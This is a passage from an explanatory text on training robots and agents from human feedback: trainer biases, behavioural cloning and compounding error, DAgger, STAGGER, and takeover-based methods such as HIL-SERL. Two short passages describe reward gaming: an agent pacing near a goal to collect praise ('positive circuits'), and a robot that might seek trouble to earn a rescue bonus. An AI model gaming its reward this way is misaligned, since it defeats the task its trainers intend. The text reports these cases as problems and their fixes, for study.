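Trainers sometimes give less feedback because their attention wanes, which calls for a different remedy. Knox, Glass and colleagues built a Tetris agent that responded to a drop in feedback by choosing moves it predicted to be worse. Trainers then gave more feedback, but it was unclear whether the agent learned better from it. In another experiment, 27 people knew that they were teaching the agent, while 30 believed that they were only critiquing a recording. What they believed made little difference to how often they gave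 feedback or how well the agent learned.

People also tend to praise more than they blame. For a pilot study in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed clear failures, yet participants gave on average 1.7 times as much positive as negative feedback. When the same robot had a cuter face, the ratio was 2.7, although with so few people the difference could be chance (p = 0.061). Eggers and colleagues also cite Knox and Stone's earlier finding that 17% of trainers kept praising a Tetris agent that played terribly. But the two authors who trained the Minecraft agents gave mostly negative feedback at the start, when the agents were doing badly.

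The bias does the most damage when the agent adds up scores over a long time. Suppose a kind trainer in the corridor gives +1 for each step right but only −0.5 for each step left. Walking from the middle to the goal earns 2, and then the attempt ends. Pacing back and forth earns 0.5 per lap, so after five laps the agent has earned more than it would have by walking to the goal. Knox and Stone call this problem "positive circuits". An agent with this problem keeps moving near the goal without finishing.

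They identify two remedies. The agent can value only the immediate score, as TAMER does, and then it always steps right. Or the designer can make the task continuous, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and keeps collecting scores. Walking to the goal then scores an average of 1 per step, compared with 0.25 for pacing. Unlike TAMER, GUIDE adds up scores, but its maze games also subtract 1 point per step, which should cancel out even constant praise.

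Eggers and colleagues tried a more direct correction, which randomly turns some praise into blame when the trainer has been praising poor actions. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, this method did better than plain TAMER, though the agent still ended every attempt with a negative score. The method uses a written reward to identify poor actions, so it can't help in tasks without one.

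Asking people for scores at fixed moments may strengthen the bias. In Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues' *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a robot delivered and collected them. One group got a prompt after every third crate, asking whether the robot had kept enough distance. The other group opened the same question whenever they liked. Prompted answers were positive 93% of the time, compared with 78% for self-initiated ones. The prompted group gave almost twice as much feedback with no measurable extra effort, but the self-initiated feedback much more closely matched how safe people said they had felt.

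The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have made people more generous. The robot also didn't learn from the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback would train it better. But a trainer who wants to hear about near misses should at least let people report them when they happen. Some people will then give no feedback, like the four participants whom Coroiu and colleagues excluded for that reason.

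Shifting standards are harder to demonstrate. Knox and Stone conjectured in 2009 that trainers expect more as the agent improves, and the dog experiment supports them. Ji and Chen looked for this effect in the GUIDE data and found that the same person often gave very different scores to clips that looked nearly identical but came at least 100 steps apart. A rising standard or lapses of attention could explain the difference. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that eight people rating recorded clips often gave different ratings to clips with similar game scores. Some differences may reflect real preferences that the game score doesn't measure.

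A model trained to predict the raw scores receives contradictory labels, and its error on held-out clips stays high however long it trains. Comparing only scores given within a few seconds of each other avoids much of this problem. When Ji and Chen removed the 5-second window from their method, the agents did noticeably worse.

Some people are better trainers than others. In the CREW study, people who did well at mentally rotating shapes and predicting a ball's movement trained better agents in Find Treasure, and those with faster reflexes trained better agents in Hide-and-Seek. These are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues draw no general conclusion from them. Small studies can miss such differences, and half of the 20 robot studies in Coroiu and colleagues' review had fewer than 25 participants. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a count showing that fewer than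 half of the preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors.

If only one person trains an agent and it performs poorly, researchers can't tell whether the cause is the task, the algorithm or the trainer. Having two or three people each train a copy from the same starting point would help separate these causes, and would take perhaps 10 minutes per person. With more trainers, voting largely removes the problem. Ji and Chen's voting method did about as well with all 50 people as with the 15 best.

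## Copying demonstrations

A trainer who scores an agent live has to stay alert, score consistently and react in time. Someone who can do the task well can avoid these demands by recording demonstrations instead. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. It uses no rewards, and the agent doesn't have to act during training, so training for longer takes no extra human time.

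### How behavioural cloning works

The demonstrator performs the task several times with the agent's own controls, for example by steering a robot arm remotely. At each step the computer stores what the agent's sensors registered and which action the demonstrator chose. Training then adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The usual measure of failure is the log loss, a sum over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a:

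log loss = Σ log(1 / π(a | s)).

If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, the pair adds 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so a pair adds much more when the policy nearly rules out what the demonstrator did.

Engineers usually hold back some of the demonstrations and compute the loss on those too. This validation loss shows whether the policy has memorised its training data. Then they let the policy act on its own and count how often it succeeds. This test is slower, but it is still needed because several of the failures described below leave the validation loss low.

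Demonstrations are a fast way to collect data. If a robot takes 20 actions a second, one minute of demonstration gives 1,200 observation-action pairs, and scoring that many actions at 4 seconds each would take 80 minutes. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) used Libero, a benchmark of 130 robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. If each demonstration takes a minute, including putting the objects back, one task needs 50 minutes of human work and the whole benchmark about 108 hours.

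### How small mistakes add up

A cloned policy learns from situations the demonstrator reached. Once it makes a mistake, it may end up somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes. This problem is called compounding error. For instance, if a cloned driving policy lets the car drift towards the kerb, its training data may contain no recordings of a car that close.

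Suppose that at each step the policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the rest of the attempt. On average, it loses about 5 steps in an attempt of 100 steps and 368 in an attempt of 1,000. The longer attempt loses about 75 times as many steps, though it is only ten times as long, because it has more chances for a mistake and each mistake can ruin more remaining steps. If the policy could undo every mistake immediately, it would lose an average of 0.1 steps in the short attempt and 1 in the long one, so the loss would grow only tenfold.

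In general, with a mistake rate of ε, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the attempt is about εH, and on average it ruins half the steps. The expected damage is therefore about εH²/2, as long as εH is small. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that this is as bad as it gets, up to a constant factor. If a step can earn at most 1 point, and the policy differs from the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own trajectories, then

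J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ C · εH²,

where J is the expected total reward and C is a constant. They also found a problem with only three situations in which the damage really does grow this fast. For years this result was a main argument for bringing the expert back during training to correct the learner, which takes more human time.

### When longer tasks need no extra demonstrations

The quadratic bound takes the mistake rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how good a policy one gets from n demonstrations. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, cloning by log loss gives

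J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the training could choose from. The horizon H doesn't appear, so if success earns 1 point at the end, a task of 1,000 steps needs no more demonstrations than one of 100, provided the policies needed are no more complex. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

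The five-square corridor has three inner squares and two actions, so there are eight possible policies. With 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.046 points. The formula is useful for what it implies about long tasks, but not for deciding how many demonstrations to collect, since one from each inner square would be enough to learn the corridor perfectly.

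The proof compares the learner and the expert over whole attempts. Until the first step where the learner would act differently from the expert, both face the same situations. The chance that they differ somewhere in an attempt is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the demonstrations alone are enough to estimate it. After the first difference, the learner can lose at most R.

This fits with the earlier arithmetic. Suppose n demonstrations reduce the chance of any mistake during an attempt to about 10%. Over 100 steps, that is 0.1% per step, and the policy loses 5 steps on average. Over 1,000 steps, each demonstration contains ten times as many examples, so the chance of a mistake falls to 0.01% per step, and the policy loses 48 steps on average. A task ten times as long therefore leads to a loss about ten times as large.

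Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. After they rescaled the rewards to be comparable, a simulated stick figure that learned to walk from demonstrations did about equally well at every horizon. In the Atari game Beamrider, longer horizons helped slightly. But the clones did worse with longer horizons at steering a car around obstacles, where the effect was mild, and at closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the tasks becoming harder, since the expert's network also had to become more complex to handle longer bracket sequences.

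The experiments favoured cloning in one respect. Each expert was a neural network and its learner had the same architecture, so some setting of the learner was certain to reproduce the expert exactly. The theorem also assumes that such a setting exists. That isn't certain with a human demonstrator, who may see things that the robot's camera doesn't or remember things that the policy has no memory for.

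Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied cloning without that assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if the best available policy produces attempts that differ only slightly, in statistical terms, from the expert's, cloning by log loss can pick a policy whose attempts differ by about H times as much. They also proved that no other training measure that adds up errors step by step can avoid this growth. A different kind of algorithm can avoid it in principle, but it needs an impractical amount of computing.

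The guarantee weakens in two further cases. If the policy has separate settings for every step, the number of possible policies grows with the horizon and the quadratic growth returns. This rarely matters, because nearly all current systems use one network for all steps. A more common problem is that the demonstrator's behaviour varies, for example by passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The shortfall can then shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. A trainer can save work by asking all demonstrators to use the same technique.

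### Continuous actions

The theorem also assumes that the learner can choose exactly the same action as the expert. That is realistic for a game with nine buttons. But a robot arm's movements can take any value, and a learner that predicts 3.02 millimetres when the expert moved 3.00 has made a small error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data can make such errors arbitrarily small without making the actions match exactly. The learner is then wrong at almost every step by the measure Foster and colleagues use, so their guarantee no longer gives a useful bound on its performance.

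The outcome depends on whether the small errors fade or grow. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a vehicle is x millimetres off its line. At each step, the deviation becomes 1.1x plus the driver's correction in one type of vehicle, and −1.1x plus the correction in a second type. An expert knows the vehicle and stays exactly on the line, so the recordings look the same for both types. A learner that starts 1 millimetre off therefore has to guess how to correct. If it corrects by −1.1x, it returns to the line in one step in the first type, but more than doubles the deviation at every step in the second. If it does nothing, the deviation grows by 10% per step in both and reaches 117 millimetres after 50 steps. Whatever fixed multiple of x it chooses as its correction, the deviation grows by at least 10% per step in one of the two types.

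This vehicle is unstable by itself, but Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem covers stable systems, in which disturbances fade if the learner does nothing. Doing nothing would be safe there, but it would fail to copy the expert's demonstrated actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for any learner whose actions vary smoothly with the situation, the error in some of these systems grows roughly as 1.05^H over H steps, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

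In another test of cloning, on a system built to be this difficult, the validation loss fell during training while the policy's behaviour got worse. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

The two papers don't contradict each other, since one assumes that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly and the other studies what happens when it can't. It is harder to tell which case applies to a given robot. The walking stick figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its performance didn't get worse over 500 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially, but they designed their test system to produce that growth. A robot whose mechanics tolerate small errors may never show it. But small errors can still matter a great deal at particular moments. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model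 with Online Residual Imitation*, observe that current robot models can usually reach, grasp and carry objects but fail at the final contact, for example when a connector lands slightly to one side of its socket.

Engineers can limit the growth of errors in several ways without asking the expert for corrections. The most common is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several before taking another. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable by itself. The policy then can't react harmfully to its own small errors, and they fade before the next observation. Many robot arms are stable in this sense, because a fast low-level controller pulls the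 arm to whatever position the policy commands.

For systems that are stable only when the expert is in control, the same paper recommends adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. In simulated running and walking tasks, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. It adds little human time, but the demonstrator has to cope with a robot that doesn't move exactly as directed.

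Another option is to round each action to one of a fixed set of values, which makes exact matching possible again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon, but their proof requires stable dynamics and a policy whose choices change smoothly with the situation.

Chunking works well in practice, but it is less clear whether this is because it prevents compounding error. Lazzati and colleagues compared it with a policy that chooses one action at a time from an observation several steps old. On 90 Libero tasks, the delayed policy matched or beat chunking. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, perhaps because people take a moment to react. Old observations also reduced compounding error, and on other tasks chunking had a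 further benefit, similar to averaging several models. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied the amount of data and found that compounding errors played a large role only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. Many trainers have fewer than that, so they may still want to test for compounding error by running the policy for twice as long as usual and checking whether failures become much more than twice as common.

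### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions correctly for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and because the light is off, the network doesn't brake. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn to brake for what is in the road, such as a pedestrian.

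De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the Atari game Pong, for example, they showed it as a small number in the corner of the screen, which lowered the validation loss but also lowered the score. Across the games and control tasks, policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level as policies without it, or never reached it.

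They also cite an earlier study in which Wang and colleagues trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one was given information about where the car had recently been.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

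An engineer who chose between the two policies by validation error would have picked the worse driver. The typical sign of causal confusion is that an extra input improves prediction but makes the policy act worse. An engineer can check for it by training a second policy without a suspect input, such as the agent's speed or last action, and comparing how well the two act.

De Haan and colleagues automated this search. They trained a single network while hiding random combinations of inputs, so that it could act on any combination. They let it act with various combinations and used the total rewards to work out which inputs it should rely on. If no reward is available, an expert can say what to do in a few situations where the network's actions differ most between combinations. Both methods require the person to supply something beyond the original demonstrations.

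When the misleading cue is known in advance, training may need no extra interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that see several past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. Its method targets only that cue, the previous action, and trains only on recorded demonstrations.

Guo and colleagues call the problem "a standing hazard" and list recent cases in large robot models, including some that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore spoken or written instructions. They also found a version that no amount of data can fix. They wanted a small network to learn corrections to a large robot model from an operator who sometimes took over. In the obvious design, the small network sees the action the large model is about to take and learns to predict how the operator's action differs from it. The small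 network can then cancel the large model's action exactly, which leaves it to learn the whole task alone from a few examples. Guo and colleagues removed that input, and two hours of human data then raised a real robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

### Limits set by the demonstrator

Even perfect cloning only makes the agent as good as its demonstrator. All the bounds above measure how far the agent falls short of the demonstrator, who may be mediocre. A clone can do slightly better if the demonstrator makes occasional random slips, because a policy that always takes the most probable action leaves them out. It can't remove a habit, such as always braking late, because nothing in the recordings marks the habit as a fault. Training on scores doesn't have this limit, and most of the people who trained Deep TAMER at Bowling ended up with an agent that outplayed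 them.

Some tasks, such as controlling every joint of a simulated walking figure, have no human demonstrator. Researchers who study cloning on these tasks usually get demonstrations from another program. The expert walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments learned from a written reward by reinforcement learning. This is fine for testing a theory, but someone with such a reward wouldn't need to train on human judgement.

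The agent may also be unable to copy the expert. In Christiano's block tower example, the agent is clumsier than the expert and topples the tower whenever it works at the expert's speed. The log loss penalises any probability that the policy gives to slower movements, since they never occur in the recordings. It doesn't measure whether the tower falls, so more demonstrations of the same kind would only make the policy favour fast movements more strongly.

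The expert could fix this by stacking slowly too. This is easy with blocks, but in general the expert would need to know what the agent can do, and finding a method within the agent's abilities may be harder than doing the task. Christiano suggested training a second network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and letting the expert use its output to act more like the agent. He called this "meeting halfway" and was unsure whether it could work. A simpler check is to ask the expert to do the task using only the agent's sensors and controls. If a person who sees only the robot's camera image can't do the task, the robot is unlikely to learn it from recordings of someone who saw more.

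### Writers who know more than the model

Language models learn to write by behavioural cloning, both in the first stage of training, on huge amounts of existing text, and in later training on example answers that people write for it. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Each token is a step, so a long answer has a horizon of hundreds or thousands of steps.

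The block tower example has a counterpart here, where the writer has information that the model lacks. Suppose people write answers to questions about when minor poets were born. They know the years or look them up, so they always give one. Most of these poets are absent from the model's earlier training data, but it can infer from a name and a country that the year probably lies within a certain 50-year range. If it spreads its probability evenly over those years, its log loss is log 50, or 3.9 per question. If it instead gives half its probability to "I don't know", each year gets only 1%, and the loss rises to 4.6. Training therefore leads the model to name a year without expressing doubt, and the year will be wrong 98% of the time.

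The validation loss doesn't reveal that the model is guessing a date, because the held-out answers also come from people who knew the date. The model's own text also contains no sign that it guessed. In the training data, a date is good evidence that the writer knew it, and a sensible continuation builds on it. The model continues in the same way from a date it has just made up, and may add invented details that fit.

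In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues trained a language model on questions and answers and varied how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could have answered from its earlier knowledge. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm. This suggests that example answers are more useful for showing a model how to use what it knows than for teaching it new facts.

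More capable models have learned more facts, but training still encourages guessing wherever the writers know something the model has not learned. Rohatgi and colleagues mention related mismatches, such as a small model trained on a more powerful model's output, or a model too limited to represent all the text on the internet. Their result on growing errors applies here too, so a long answer can go wrong even when each token is nearly as good as the teacher's.

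One remedy is to fit the demonstrations to the model. Before the writers start, the trainer asks the model each question several times, and for questions it keeps getting wrong, the example answer is "I don't know". This takes some computing but little human time if the correct answers are already available. The examples become outdated when a later model can answer more of the questions, because they would train it to answer "I don't know" even when it could answer correctly. Scoring the model's own answers avoids that problem. If a correct year earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess among 50 equally likely years scores −0.96 points on average, so the model does better to answer "I don't know".

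## Correcting the learner in the situations it reaches

Interactive imitation deals with compounding error by asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached. If a cloned driving policy drifts towards the kerb, the next batch of training data includes the expert's steering corrections.

### How DAgger works

The standard algorithm is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It has five steps:

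1. The expert does the task, and behavioural cloning trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy does the task by itself while the computer records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert goes through these situations and names the right action in each.
4. The trainer adds the new pairs of situation and action to all the earlier data, and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the trainer keeps the policy that does best in a test.

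The learner's behaviour determines which situations enter the data, and the expert supplies the action recorded for each one. Each new policy trains on all the data collected so far, so it learns to handle unusual situations without losing the ability to handle ordinary ones.

Suppose the final policy differs from the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in its own attempts. The earlier quadratic bound measured ε on the expert's attempts, which say little about how the policy behaves after a mistake. With ε measured on the policy's own attempts,

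J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ μ · H · ε.

Here μ is the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A task is recoverable if μ is small. Ross and colleagues proved that after roughly μH rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies has an ε almost as low as any single policy could achieve on all the situations collected. That policy's shortfall therefore meets this bound up to a constant.

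With the earlier mistake rate of 0.1% and attempts of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1 step if each mistake ruins only one step (μ = 1). If one mistake ruins everything that follows, μ can be as large as 1,000. The bound is then 1,000 steps, the length of the whole attempt, so it guarantees nothing.

Because μ describes the worst situation, one dangerous place is enough to make it large. In the five-square corridor, a step left from the middle loses no reward, since an expert would walk back, but the same step from the leftmost inner square ends the attempt. That loses the full reward of 1, the most any attempt can earn, so μ is 1.

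Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert. The policy steered a kart at fixed speed around a track floating in space, using a small image of the screen. Cloning didn't improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. A lap had about 1,000 steps at 5 steps a second, so 15 laps took about 50 minutes.

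In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck. The policy trained with DAgger eventually learned to do this, and travelled about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. It did slightly better when the expert took some of the actions in early rounds, possibly because the data then contained fewer near-identical pictures of Mario stuck.

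### Labels on every action again

Like per-action scoring, DAgger takes a lot of human time because a person has to label every action the agent takes. Each label must name the right action, which is harder than scoring the one the agent took. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels in each of 20 rounds, which would take a person 111 hours at 4 seconds per label. Ross and colleagues instead got the labels from a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly.

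The total is still far below the 50 million steps of an Atari run, because the learner starts from demonstrations and the expert tells it what to do. But labelling actions after the fact is awkward. For example, an expert steering along with a recording of a car gets no response from it, so they can't feel whether their last correction was too strong. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, cite earlier work in which such labels were inconsistent.

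It is also unclear whether this extra work helps. In Foster and colleagues' comparison, DAgger's shortfall given n fully labelled attempts is at most about μH · log|Π| / n, and cloning's is at most about R · log|Π| / n, where R is again the most that an attempt can earn. If every step can earn a point and μ is 1, both μH and R equal H, so the two bounds match. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on cloning in the number of attempts the expert has to label.

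### Asking about one situation per attempt

Li and Zhang instead measure the expert's effort by the number of situations labelled, which allows the expert to label only part of an attempt. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy and picks one random step from the attempt for the expert to label. It updates the policy immediately and then starts another attempt. Neighbouring steps tend to provide similar information, so it makes sense to use each label on a new attempt by the latest policy.

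Suppose one such correction costs C times as much as one step of a demonstration. A budget that pays for N corrections would then pay for C · N demonstrated steps, or C · N / H whole demonstrations. Leaving out constants and the allowance for bad luck, the two bounds on the shortfall are

cloning: R · H · log|Π| / (C · N)

STAGGER: μ · H · log|Π| / N.

Cloning's bound is R / (μC) times STAGGER's, so STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is much smaller than R/μ. For example, if an attempt can earn 20 points and a wrong action loses at most 1 point, R/μ is 20. If a correction also costs three times as much as a demonstrated step (C = 3), cloning's bound is about 6.7 times STAGGER's.

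For fast robots, C can be much larger. At 20 actions a second, a demonstrated step takes 0.05 seconds. If naming one action takes 4 seconds, C is 80, and in the same example cloning's bound is a quarter of STAGGER's. The analysis also doesn't count the time the learner's attempts take. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a real robot would need 50 seconds for a 1,000-step attempt that yields one label. STAGGER therefore suits slow decisions that a person can judge from a still picture, such as which object to pick up next.

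Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated walking and running bodies. Each attempt lasted 1,000 steps, and trained networks served as the experts. STAGGER often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. Its advantage was clearer on the harder tasks than on the two easier ones, Ant and Hopper. For Walker, one of the harder tasks, they suggest that corrections would be worthwhile even if each took three times as much effort as a demonstrated step. The proof doesn't cover these tasks, because their actions are continuous.

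A learner that starts from nothing wastes many questions because it fails before reaching any interesting situations. WARM-STAGGER therefore starts with demonstrations and considers only policies that agree with them. Li and Zhang illustrate the benefit with an artificial problem that resembles driving along a cliff edge. A beginner keeps falling off, so it learns the road slowly from corrections. Demonstrations teach the road quickly, but they never show a rest area where a learner can get stuck, because the expert never goes there. A modest set of demonstrations plus a handful of corrections solves the problem with far less expert effort than either source alone.

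On the simulated bodies, WARM-STAGGER did best when each correction counted as two demonstrated steps in the labelling budget, provided the share of demonstrations was suitable. Li and Zhang tried using an eighth, a quarter and a half of the labels for demonstrations. The best share varied between tasks, so a trainer would have to find it by experiment.

### Taking over only when needed

Most robot trainers reduce the number of corrections in a different way. In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot work and takes the controls when it needs help. Everything the person does until they hand back control becomes training data. The person can feel the robot respond and supplies corrections as fast as demonstrations, so C is close to 1 for the steps they control.

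But the person still has to watch while the robot acts on its own. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned, and they controlled it for about 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps. Takeovers reduced the number of labelled actions by about four-fifths, but they don't shorten the session as long as each person watches one robot.

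Researchers often simulate the human supervisor by assuming that people step in when the robot takes a bad action. The study found little support for this. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What set the takeovers apart was that the robot had made no progress for a while. The researchers' model of a supervisor captures this by comparing V, the expected future reward, with its value k steps earlier:

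chance of takeover = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here δ is the least progress that satisfies the supervisor, and α is larger than β. The researchers ranked six training methods by their success with simulated supervisors. The ranking matched the one from real people when the simulated supervisors followed this model, but not when they took over at random or in response to single bad actions. However, the researchers had tuned k and δ on recordings of real people, and six methods are few for such a comparison.

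People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations. Sometimes the person and the robot were simply solving the task in different ways, such as one grasping an object from the left and the other from the right. A policy that copies every correction may learn to alternate between the two. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, likewise treats takeovers as data of mixed quality. It cites work on robot hands in which the operator's hand position didn't match the robot's at takeover, causing a sudden jump.

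Software can also help decide when to correct the policy. For *HELP*, described further below, Zhai and colleagues trained a predictor to distinguish camera images from moments when a supervisor called for a takeover from images of normal work. Both the predictor and the supervisor can then trigger a request for help. *HIL-UMI* (2026) describes a method that needs no robot during data collection. A person does the task with a handheld device while software computes what the policy would do. The software starts collecting data when the two differ enough to suggest that the situation is unfamiliar to the policy. On a table-clearing task, this worked better than HG-DAgger and took less time per recorded frame. However, because the policy never controls anything during collection, the data can miss situations that only its own mistakes would lead to.

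The share of each attempt that the person controls is a useful sign of progress. If it stays high, the policy isn't learning from the corrections. The success rate during training is less informative because the person may have rescued many of the successful attempts, so the trainer should regularly run a batch of attempts without help.

### Combining corrections with the robot's own practice

A robot that only imitates corrections copies their flaws, so many recent systems also let it practise, with a reward for finishing the task. The best-known example is HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). For each task, an operator first spends about 5 minutes recording images, typically 200 of success and 1,000 of failure. A detector trained on these images later gives the robot a reward of 1 for success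 and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and supervises the robot while it practises, taking over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck.

The demonstrations and corrections go into one data store, and the robot's own experience and the same corrections go into another. Each training update draws equally on both stores, so human examples make up at least half of the data even after hours of practice. But the reward determines what the robot finally learns to do, so the robot can abandon a correction if it finds a way to earn more reward.

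Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train robots in twelve skills, such as inserting a memory card into a computer and fitting a timing belt onto pulleys. The robots succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each skill. The timing belt took 6 hours of training and the other skills took 1 to 2.5 hours each, for a total of just under 24 hours. The imitation policies they were compared with succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. Most of those policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using about as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6.

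On two of the tasks, further tests showed how much each ingredient contributed:

| Training method | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 0% | 0% |
| Practice with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% |
| Practice with 20–30 demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% |

On these tasks, a few corrections thus helped more than 170 extra demonstrations did. In a third task, flipping an object in a pan, practice with 200 demonstrations was enough to reach 100%. An operator can hardly step in during a flip, so demonstrations are more practical there.

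The operator's share of control fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted. They advise operators to make short, specific corrections and not to regularly finish the task themselves, because the algorithm then overestimates how promising the earlier situations were, and training can become unstable.

Teegavarapu and colleagues faced a related problem. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the reward whenever the person is in control, which encourages the robot to try what the person did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the actions just before the takeover, so the robot would learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. They prevent this by keeping two estimates of future reward. The first, which guides the robot, includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the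 second, which excludes the bonus.

HIL-SERL learns one narrow skill at a time. At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, started from a large policy that had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. They improved it on longer jobs, such as folding laundry and making espresso, in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over to correct mistakes.
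2. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.
3. A second network learns to predict, from the current situation, how many steps remain until success.
4. The software uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and labels it positive or negative. Corrections always count as positive.
5. The policy learns to predict all the recorded actions, with the positive or negative label as an extra input. When the robot works, this input is set to positive.

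In this scheme, a single human judgement of an attempt lasting several minutes labels each of its thousands of actions. Failed attempts are useful because the policy learns which actions go with the negative label.

Each round of training on cardboard box assembly used 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator intervened. If every attempt ran to the 10-minute limit, the operator would have spent 60 hours per round watching those 360. After two rounds, the robot completed about twice as many boxes per hour as before, and succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling a box within the limit. Folding T-shirts and shorts needed no corrections. With 300 attempts per round and a verdict on each, success exceeded 90% after the first round, and the robot folded 50% more items per hour after two.

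Amin and colleagues therefore see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to perfect its behaviour, because interrupting a robot is disruptive, even experts correct inconsistently, and a takeover can't easily teach the robot to work a little faster. In another test, they wanted the robot to always fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. Two rounds of 600 attempts, with verdicts but no corrections, raised success to 97%.

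### Several robots per person

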